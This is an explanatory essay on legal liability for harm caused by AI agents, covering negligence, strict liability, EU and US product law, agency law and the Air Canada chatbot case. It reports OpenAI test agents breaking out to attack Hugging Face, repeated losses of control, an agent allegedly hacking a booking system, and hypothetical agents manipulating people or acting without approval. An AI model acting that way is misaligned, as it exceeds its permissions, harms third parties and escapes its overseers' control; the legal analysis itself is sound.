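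Some of the California Attorney General's allegations go beyond the July attack. He says that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet decided whether any of this is true.

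The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. It also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost, and to pay $2,500 for each violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 for each defendant. If the court instead counted each person OpenAI had misled, and there were a million of them, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds that Bonta wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he is challenging.

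These grounds suit a regulator better than negligence would, because the state does not have to show that OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care and can ask for protection against future attacks. But a finding that OpenAI deceived the public would not settle whether its tests were careless, and a company that made no public promises about safety would be harder to sue for deception.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had since the attack published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had worked constructively with the attorney general's office, a claim Bonta disputes.

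The point about other labs helps OpenAI if it shows that the company was as careful as its competitors. But it also makes the attack look more foreseeable. If every major lab knew that agents might ignore their limits, OpenAI had more reason to prepare for that.

### A standard of care while practice is still changing

A court cannot easily compare a developer with its careful competitors if nobody agrees on what being careful involves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Position Paper* (2022) argues that the necessary level of care is hard to determine while AI changes so quickly, and that judges will probably know less about the technology than developers do. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, cites these problems to argue for strict liability.

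A danger in the meantime is that courts will treat standard industry practice as good enough. An article in Noema argues that American developers are liable only if they fail to take well-established precautions that would have prevented the injury. Suppose a developer ran all the standard tests before releasing a model, and a criminal then got around its safeguards and used it for a huge internet scam. The article says the developer would probably escape liability, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

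American law does not require this, though it may be a fair prediction of what courts would do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. Judge Hand, who later wrote the barge decision, held the owners liable anyway, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Monitoring AI agents during cybersecurity tests could be a modern equivalent, since the method was available before developers applied it to all their research.

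Published safety policies can make the standard more definite. Since the attack, OpenAI has set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring software finds something worrying. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If another developer received a similar alert in 2027 and let its test run for a week, OpenAI's policy would be good evidence that a faster response was feasible. The evidence would not be conclusive, because a small developer may not have staff available all night. But that developer could still switch off its riskiest tests when no one is on duty.

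Incident reports mainly affect what counts as foreseeable. OpenAI calls the July attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation. Before it, a developer could at least argue that nobody had seen such an attack. Now that OpenAI has published the details, no major developer can plausibly claim it did not expect agents to break out of a test. Such reports are most reliable where a company admits something against its own interest. OpenAI's claim that its normal safeguards would have caught the agents deserves more caution, which is one reason to have outsiders examine the evidence. OpenAI brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour.

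Relying on these documents could discourage companies from writing them. A developer that promises a 30-minute response gives future claimants a deadline to enforce, so its lawyers may prefer a promise to act "promptly". A&O Shearman sees a similar problem in the UK statement, because a vendor that issues safety updates may be more likely to owe a duty of care. The firm thinks the risk of being careless by not updating will usually outweigh the added risk of owing that duty. That is probably true of updates, which customers notice, but less so of internal safety policies, which a company can leave vague or unpublished. A legal requirement to publish these policies would reduce the problem.

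Courts can find negligence without a complete set of rules, as they did with careless drivers before there were detailed traffic laws. Some duties are already clear enough to apply to developers of agents, such as investigating serious alerts, keeping records, fixing known weaknesses and warning victims quickly. It is much less clear how much testing is enough before a release, or how low the chance of a breakout must be. Developers will probably learn what the law required on those two points only after a court has ruled on someone's loss.

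Reasonable care will not prevent all harm. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if careful use of agents still leaves a risk to third parties. In the earlier example, a developer that pays $2 million for the safeguard has acted reasonably, but a 1% yearly chance of a $100 million harm remains. Under negligence, the victims would bear this expected harm of $1 million a year.

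## Should a company pay for its agent's harm even if it took care?

Under strict liability, the developer in the safeguard example would pay for the $1 million of expected harm a year that remains after it buys the safeguard. Suppose the product earns $0.6 million a year after all other costs, including the safeguard. Under negligence, the developer keeps this profit and runs the product, even though the expected harm to strangers is greater than the profit. Under strict liability, the developer expects to lose $0.4 million a year, so it will withdraw the product unless it can make it safer.

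The developer would buy the safeguard under either rule, because it costs less than the harm it prevents. The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that both rules can lead a company to take sensible precautions, but only strict liability makes it count the remaining harm when it decides whether to carry on an activity and how much of it to do.

### The case for strict liability

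In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil explains why negligence cases tend not to examine the decision to release an AI model. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether she needed such a large car or whether her trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects courts to examine an AI developer's tests and safeguards in the same way, without asking whether it should have released a model it poorly understood. Sometimes the best available safeguards aren't good enough and the responsible choice is to wait, which a developer has a financial reason to do if it must pay for all the harm.

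Strict liability also spares victims from proving what went wrong inside the company. Much of the evidence that OpenAI was careless before the Hugging Face attack comes from dates and decisions that OpenAI published itself. Someone harmed by a more secretive developer's agent would need the developer's internal alerts and logs, and probably an expert to interpret them. The difficulty varies, though. A rejection email gives a court much less evidence of fault than a traffic violation does. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone, as the law professor Anat Lior points out in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

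Companies also know of precautions that courts would never hear about. Suppose an engineer thinks of a check that costs $300,000 a year and would prevent $500,000 of expected harm by halving the remaining 1% chance of disaster. Under negligence, the developer gains little by adopting it, since a court is unlikely to learn that it was possible. Under strict liability, the check saves the developer $200,000 a year.

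This argument only works if liability falls on the company that can reduce the risk. If the model's developer had to pay for every mistake by the supermarket's recruiting agent, it would be paying partly for the supermarket's decision to skip human review, and the supermarket would have less reason to reconsider.

### The case against

A company may be unable to charge for all the good its product does. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that agents mostly resemble traditional products and need only targeted changes to the law. But he lists benefits to outsiders among the few things that make AI liability distinctive. The table compares three invented products, each with the safeguard in place. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

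| Product | Profit before liability | Benefit to outsiders | Expected harm | Net benefit to society | Runs under negligence? | Runs under strict liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.4 | Yes | No |
| B | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Yes | No |

Strict liability gets the right result for A and B but stops C, which might be a research agent whose discoveries other laboratories use for free. Weil replies that if AI's benefits exceed its risks, developers and customers should be willing to carry on at roughly the same pace, with customers paying higher prices. That is true of B, but the people who benefit from C aren't its customers. Still, negligence keeps C going only by leaving its victims to bear $1 million of harm, so the victims in effect subsidise everyone else. A public grant of $0.5 million a year would also keep C going,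 and seems fairer.

The $1 million is an average, based on a 1% chance each year that the developer will owe $100 million. If the developer has only $10 million, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $100,000 a year. It would then run product A even under strict liability, and the victims of a disaster would recover a tenth of their losses. Compulsory insurance would fix this if insurers could price the risk. But an insurer that couldn't tell whether the yearly chance was 0.2% or 5% wouldn't know whether to charge $0.2 million or $5 million. A cautious insurer might charge $2 million, which would end product B as well. Copies of one model can also fail on the same day, so an insurer might receive claims from all its customers at once.

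These costs fall hardest on small developers, which have less money to cover losses. They are also a problem for developers of open-weight models, who may earn nothing from a particular use and can't withdraw copies others have downloaded. Strict liability for every later use might prevent many of these releases. It would be more practical for the business that turns the model into a commercial product to pay, since it can test the product and charge for it.

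When someone uses an agent to commit a crime, strict liability would make the developer pay for that crime even if it took care. One argument for this is that criminals seldom have the money to compensate their victims. But the developer can't do much to stop a determined criminal without also restricting honest users, and making it pay for every scam would treat it as an insurer against crime. Strict liability is easier to justify when the agent does something harmful that nobody asked it to do.

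Weil accepts that strict rules might drive developers abroad. People harmed in a stricter country could still sue those developers, but might struggle to collect from any with few assets there.

### Harm too large to compensate

Some possible disasters, such as Weil's example of an AI system that kills a million people, would bankrupt any developer and exhaust its insurance. Once a company faces bankruptcy, the threat of further damages gives it no reason to prevent even greater harm. Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages to ordinary compensation for smaller incidents that could easily have been much worse.

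Weil imagines an agent that can't find enough volunteers for a risky drug trial, so it manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. The company can afford to compensate them, but the incident suggests that a more capable system might have done far more damage. He would make the company pay for that risk too.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and a developer and its insurers could pay at most $1 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could add $100 million to the damages for each near miss, and developers would in effect pay for the catastrophe in advance. If there are only ten, courts would have to add $10 billion to the damages for each, which the developer couldn't pay. Weil acknowledges that his proposal depends on near misses being common, and that if they are rare, lawmakers might have to require official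 approval before a developer deploys a model.

Courts would have to estimate these odds for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. American law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. If the victims of a near miss had lost $5 million, an extra $100 million would be 20 times their loss.

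Weil also wants developers to carry more insurance as their models gain more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's announcement of his talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to three authors who thought liability should mainly fill gaps until regulators had proper rules. For the largest disasters, those authors seem to have the better argument, because a regulator can stop a release before anyone gets hurt. Liability looks more useful for harm that is common enough to price and small enough to pay for.

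### Would American courts impose it?

American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Weil thinks they can and should add the development of the most advanced AI to these activities. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to do so under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence. Calo thinks liability for negligence can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

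Calo is probably right about what courts will do. Under the traditional test, courts weigh how common an activity is, how valuable it is to the community, and how dangerous it remains when people take care. Using an agent to book interviews is common and fairly safe. Training a highly capable model is much rarer, so Weil's argument is stronger if a court treats training as the relevant activity. But courts have mostly applied this doctrine to physical injury and property damage, which would leave out much of the harm agents cause.

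In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) instead propose holding the people and companies behind an AI agent to objective standards, which judge conduct regardless of intent. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, and AI agents don't have intentions in the way people do. Without objective standards, a company might therefore escape liability by replacing an employee with an agent.

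The right standard depends on the work, and could be reasonable care, strict liability, or the especially high duty of a fiduciary, such as a trustee, who must put a client's interests first. Ayres and Balkin's general principle is that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. This is a good answer to companies that would deny responsibility because an agent has no intentions, but it doesn't support strict liability for everything agents do. For faults in a model's design, Ayres and Balkin prefer a comparison with defective product cases, in which courts weigh a design's risks against its usefulness.

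### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has extended strict liability for defective products to software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853, 2024) replaces a 1985 directive. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the new directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An agent that went on sale in November 2026 therefore stays under the old rules, unless a later change is large enough to make it a new product.

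The directive treats software as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and it expressly includes AI systems. In complex cases, its rules on evidence make it easier for the victim to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts ask what the public at large may expect, and consider how the maker presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, what other products it may connect to, and whether it can keep learning. A warning alone can't make an unsafe product acceptable. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. A manufacturer therefore couldn't escape liability by using Matthias's argument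 that a learning machine's unpredictability excuses its maker.

The defect test still makes the directive less strict than it may appear. The developer that has cut the yearly chance of disaster to 1% could argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfect safety. If a court agreed, the product would not be defective and the victims would bear the remaining $1 million, as they do under negligence. It is also unclear whether people are entitled to expect an agent to be as safe as a careful employee or as the best agent on sale. The directive's only guidance is that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

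A victim can sue the manufacturer of the product and the manufacturer of a defective component. In the recruiting example, these would be the vendor and, if the fault lay in the model, the developer. A company that puts its own brand on someone else's product also counts as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses this rule for businesses that sell agents. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A distributor becomes liable if no responsible company in the EU can be found and the distributor fails to name its own supplier within a month. Nobody in the chain can use a contract to exclude liability to the victim.

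An ordinary deployer is generally not liable under the directive. The supermarket would count as a manufacturer if it built its own agent, or if it substantially modified the vendor's agent and put it into service. Changing a threshold probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification, but giving a recruiting agent new tools and a new job might, if the changes made it riskier in a way the vendor had not foreseen.

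### Changes after sale, and defences

A kettle's manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence is of little use to the makers of agents, because it doesn't cover defects caused by software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or by a lack of updates needed for safety. A vendor that can update its agent keeps that control. If a bad update makes a home-management agent turn off a freezer, the vendor can't rely on the fact that the agent worked properly when the customer bought it. If the vendor had supplied a fix that the customer failed to install, it might avoid or reduce its liability.

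A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the company itself knew. Vendors of agents will probably try this defence often, but it is hard to meet. Even if a vendor never tested how its agent treats career breaks, a test with paired résumés could have revealed the bias. The defence is more likely to work for a flaw that appears only when several agents interact in an unusual way. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product.

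There is also a defence if the defect resulted from following a legal requirement. A component maker has a defence if its part was faulty only because of the main product's design or the main manufacturer's instructions. A criminal's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product was defective. If a hacker uses a security flaw to make a woman's household agent destroy her property, she can still claim the full amount from the manufacturer.

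The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software if its authors supply it outside commercial activity. A business that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, and the original authors are not. This protects hobbyists and many researchers, but a large company can't rely on the exemption merely because it charges nothing. If it releases a free model to attract customers to its paid services, a court may well decide it was acting commercially.

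### Losses that the directive leaves out

Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. The table applies the directive's rules to some harms that a defective agent might cause.

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A heating agent lets a family's pipes freeze and burst | Yes, as property damage |
| A personal assistant deletes family photos that have no backup | Yes, as loss of data |
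| A coding agent deletes a company's live database | No: the victim is a company, and the data are professional |
| An assistant deletes files that a freelancer uses for work | No: the data are professional |
| A shopping agent wastes someone's savings | No: the loss is purely financial |
| An email agent reveals private messages | No, for the privacy breach alone |
| A recruiting agent rejects someone because of her sex | No, for the discrimination alone |

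Lost money counts if it results from damage that the directive covers, as when an injured person loses wages. Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, so a rejected applicant who became seriously depressed might have a claim. She would still need to show that the biased recruiting agent was unsafe in the directive's sense and caused her illness. Most applicants would have no claim under the directive, though they keep any rights they have under other laws.

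The exclusions leave out many of the harms that agents are most likely to cause. Axios described an Australian case in which a user asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. Losing a place in a class is neither an injury nor property damage. The uncovered losses can be much larger when agents handle money. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. A European customer in that position could not recover the money from the agent's vendor under the directive.

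The directive may also not cover harm during testing, because it applies only to products that a company has placed on the EU market or put into service there. It probably would not cover OpenAI's July attack for this reason. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive anyway, because it is a company.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of these losses. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022, and one of the Commission's examples was a person who suffered discrimination in a hiring process that used AI. Victims would still have had to show fault, so the proposal did not introduce strict liability. But courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault caused the AI's harmful output.

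The Commission announced the withdrawal on 11 February 2025, saying it did not expect the EU's institutions to agree. It was also trying to simplify EU law and make European businesses more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The withdrawal is therefore better evidence about the politics of regulation than about whether victims needed the help.

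The European Parliament debated liability again in October 2026, after the attacks by OpenAI's agents, and Socialists and Greens called for new rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that if a phone charger explodes in someone's house, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". The Product Liability Directive already does this for AI that injures people or damages their homes. She proposed going further, with a new act that also covers testing and development. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei talked with Jahangir (2026) about the gaps left by the withdrawal.

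Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in its AI Act. The Act is only a partial answer because it lets regulators fine companies but does not itself give victims a right to compensation.

### American product law and the AI LEAD Act

American states also impose liability for defective products, and their law usually recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked part in one kettle, and the maker is liable even if it was careful. A design defect affects every unit, and many courts require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The third kind is inadequate instructions or warnings. Design and warning claims often resemble negligence claims, because they depend on what the maker could reasonably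 have done.

An agent's bias usually looks like a design defect, because every copy of the model shares it. Herbosch argues that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make liability truly strict. This is convincing if the data were corrupted or mislabelled, so that the model differed from what its developer intended, but less so if the developer deliberately chose a poor dataset, since that choice was part of the design.

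A victim may first have to persuade the court that software is a product at all. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. The same reasoning could apply to agents, but this was an early ruling in one court. American product law also generally excludes purely financial losses, so, like the EU directive, it would be of little help to someone whose agent wasted her savings.

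The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025, would change both points. The Senate Judiciary Committee's copy of the bill describes AI systems as products, and its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*. A rejected applicant might therefore be able to claim lost wages from a developer if she could prove its product was at fault.

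PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists four grounds on which a developer could be liable under the bill: careless design, inadequate instructions or warnings, breach of an express promise about the product, and selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. Only the last is strict liability, as PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* notes, so a developer would not pay for all the harm its agents cause. Deployers would mainly be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Even then, they could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and able to pay, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. The firm also raises concerns about fairness, because the bill would allow lawsuits over harm from before it became law.

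The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk still listed it as "introduced" in August 2026. Since then, members of Congress have proposed narrower measures. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026: *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026: *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

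Other senators have discussed a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This is closer to negligence than to strict liability. Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

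## When does the business that put an agent to work answer for it?

Product liability mostly does not apply to the business that uses a product. But much older rules make a business liable for what people do on its behalf, and courts will have to decide how far those rules extend to software.

### The price of acting through others

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites the legal scholar Paula Dalley for the principle behind this area of law, which is that someone who chooses to do business through an agent must bear the foreseeable consequences of that choice. For example, a shopkeeper who hires ten assistants can earn more than she could alone, but there are also ten more people who might injure a customer. She takes the profit, can choose and train her assistants, and is more likely than they are to have money or insurance.

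For employees, the principle is called vicarious liability, and it applies even if the employer hired and supervised the employee well. English courts ask how closely the wrong was connected with the job. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court held the supermarket chain Morrisons liable for a petrol station attendant's assault on a customer. In 2020 it held that Morrisons was not liable for the actions of an auditor who, because of a grudge against the company, had published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues.

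A principal is also bound by contracts that its legal agent had, or appeared to have, authority to make. Suppose a supermarket appoints a head of purchasing but privately forbids her to place orders above £50,000. A supplier who doesn't know about the limit can generally enforce an order for £80,000, because the supermarket gave her a job that normally includes placing such orders.

Neither rule fits an AI agent directly. The *Restatement of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be legal agents, but notes that the *Restatement* limits its statement to the present.

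### Contracts that software makes

American legislatures addressed this question for contracts decades ago. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents", programs that a person uses to start or answer transactions without reviewing each one. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if nobody knew about the deal or read its terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, nobody can deny a contract's validity solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

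Despite the name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. The official comment on the 1999 act describes it as a tool of the person who uses it. The drafters also foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs that act autonomously, and they expected courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

Suppose the supermarket's purchasing agent orders 10,000 crates of strawberries when the store manager wanted 1,000. If the price is normal and the supplier has no reason to suspect a mistake, the supermarket will probably have to pay for them all. The 1999 act lets a person cancel after mistyping an order to someone else's program, if the program gave no chance to correct the error, but it gives no similar right to a business whose own program made the mistake.

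These statutes make it hard for a deployer to disown its agent's deals, but they don't help people harmed outside a contract, such as the rejected applicant.

### Is an AI agent like an employee?

Like an employee, an AI agent takes instructions, uses some discretion and works for the benefit of the business. Suppose a letting company's clerk carelessly turns off the heating in an empty flat in January. The pipes freeze and burst, and water ruins the flat below. The neighbour has no contract with the letting company, but can make it pay for the clerk's carelessness, even if it chose and supervised the clerk well.

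If an AI agent turns off the heating instead, the neighbour's claim becomes harder. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rules out vicarious liability here. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that vicarious liability requires the wrongdoer to be liable too, and an AI agent cannot be. The neighbour would have to show that the company itself was careless, for example by letting the agent control the heating without a minimum temperature.

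The company may therefore reduce its liability by replacing the clerk with software, which Ayres and Balkin want to prevent. A court or legislature could close the gap by asking whether the company would have been liable if a person had done the same thing. In practice the gap is probably narrow, because burst pipes are a foreseeable result of turning off the heating in January, and a company that failed to guard against them will often look careless. The gap matters most where a deployer tested its agent and limited its permissions, but the agent still caused harm.

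AI agents also differ from employees in two other ways. The Morrisons auditor was pursuing a private grudge, so the court could separate his wrong from his job. An AI agent has no private life to separate from its work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they were looking for answers to the test that OpenAI had set them. Employers also train their own staff, whereas an AI agent is more like a temporary worker whom another company trained and can retrain overnight. This is a reason to consider the developer's responsibility as well as the deployer's.

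Treating AI agents as legal agents could even help deployers avoid liability. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, warns that a principal's liability depends on how much control it has, so businesses could escape liability by failing to control their software. Principals can also argue that an agent exceeded its authority. The company whose coding agent released a fix without the head of engineering's approval could have tried that argument. If the law treats the agent only as a tool, the company cannot argue that it lacked authority, though a claimant may still have to prove that the company was careless.

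### Where agency law helps, and where its tools fail

Kolt uses agency law to identify what can go wrong when someone delegates work. He does not propose applying it directly to AI agents. Suppose a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which products the agent may sell, how it may advertise them and whether it may hire help.

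A human legal agent would have to interpret the instruction reasonably and sometimes ask what the principal wanted. She could normally appoint a subagent only if she reasonably believed the principal agreed, or in an emergency when she could not reach the principal. A deployer could build similar limits into its software, for example by requiring approval before an AI agent creates other agents.

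The *Restatement* also makes a principal liable for harm caused by its own carelessness in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent. Kolt suggests a similar rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Under that rule, the supermarket might be at fault for buying the recruiting agent without asking for bias tests, or for keeping it after several applicants had complained about how it treated career breaks.

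But Kolt argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents work badly on software. A company can offer a salesman a share of the profits, but money does not necessarily influence what an AI agent does. Training it to pursue money would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many of its failures also come from a lack of competence, which a bonus would not fix.

Monitoring is difficult because agents work fast. If the supermarket's agent rejected 9,000 applicants, a person who spent one minute on each rejection would need 150 hours to check them. Other AI agents could do the checking, but they may have similar flaws. Agents are easier to monitor than employees in one way, because developers can design them to keep detailed records of everything they do.

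Sanctions are no easier to apply. A fine or a bad reputation does not deter the recruiting agent, and switching it off may be expensive if the business depends on it. These failures strengthen the case for making a company liable, because a company responds to fines and can change what its agents are allowed to do.

Kolt would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. These can be different companies. A ten-person firm may control an agent's permissions but have far less money than the developer.

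### Duties that a business cannot hand over

A business keeps a few duties, called non-delegable duties, even if it carefully chooses someone else to do the work. The leading English case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a ten-year-old girl suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson taught by outside contractors. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her a non-delegable duty, so it would be liable if the contractors had been careless.

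Such duties are rare. They typically protect vulnerable people who are in someone else's care and have no say in how that care is provided. Hospitals owe one to patients, and employers owe their staff a safe system of work.

The taskforce added these duties to the final version of its statement after leaving them out of the draft. Its example is a National Health Service (NHS) hospital trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) explains that if a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the developer. According to Mishcon de Reya, the trust is liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

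The outcome is less clear if the developer was careful too. In *Woodland*, the authority's liability depended on whether the contractors had been careless, because a non-delegable duty normally requires that someone takes care and does not guarantee a good result. If the tool missed a tumour because its developer had skipped basic tests, the trust would have to pay. If the developer had tested it thoroughly, the patient might have to persuade a court to judge the tool's mistake as if a doctor had made it. Mishcon de Reya's summary of the taskforce's view does not mention any need to prove that the developer was careless.

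Good records would help a court decide what went wrong. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) recommends that clinicians write down why they used a tool, what they asked it and why they agreed with the answer. If an agent acted without a clinician's agreement, there would be no such record unless the hospital had set up the agent to keep one.

The supermarket owes its employees a non-delegable duty. If an agent that directs warehouse traffic sends a forklift truck into a packer's path, the supermarket would probably be liable even if it had chosen the agent carefully. The rejected applicant could not rely on that duty because she was never in the supermarket's care.

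### The Air Canada chatbot

California's Senate analysts cited *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 chatbot case from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, when they examined AB 316. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The site's chatbot said travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. It also linked to the airline's bereavement page, which excluded claims after travel.

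Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied for the lower fare within a week. Air Canada refused. One of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a $200 coupon.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The argument was weak in any case, since companies regularly have to answer for what their human representatives tell customers.

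Moffatt won a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer. Rivers rejected the airline's suggestion that customers should check one part of its website against another. He awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

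This was a small-claims decision about advice, and it does not bind other courts. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers had no reason to consider whether greater autonomy would make a difference. The ruling is persuasive on one point that also matters for agents, which is that a company cannot present software to customers as its own and then treat it as a separate party when something goes wrong.

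Many other questions remain open. The airline lost because it had been careless, so a company that had tested its software thoroughly might have a defence. The duty of care arose because Moffatt was a customer, which the supermarket's applicant is not. Moffatt read the advice before deciding to buy the tickets. If an agent had bought them without asking, the dispute would have been about whether it had permission to spend the money.

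English law would probably treat a website chatbot similarly. The law firm Slaughter and May reports the taskforce's view that a court would probably treat the chatbot's statements as made by or on behalf of the business. But the claimant would have to show that the business was careless in designing, testing or deploying the chatbot, not just that an answer was wrong. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin advise businesses to warn users that a chatbot's answers may be inaccurate. A warning gives customers a reason to check advice before relying on it, but it doesn't help someone whose booking an agent has already cancelled.

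### What regulators ask of deployers

The EU's AI Act sets out what deployers must do before anyone is harmed, whereas most court cases begin afterwards. Its main duties for deployers cover "high-risk" systems, which include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The table applies some of these duties to the recruiting agent, assuming that the supermarket operates in the EU.

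| Duty under the AI Act | What it would mean for the supermarket |
|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | Use the agent only for the kinds of hiring the vendor designed it for |
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Give the head of recruitment the time and power to overturn rejections |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it and report if it may present a serious enough risk | Stop automatic rejections and tell the vendor and the regulator if the agent appears to discriminate |
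| Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where the deployer controls them | Save the record of each score and rejection |
| Tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them | Inform applicants that it uses the agent |

The supermarket does not have to do any of this yet. The duties were set to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Under the amended *Article 113*, they will apply to recruitment and other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in certain products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts, from 2 August 2028.

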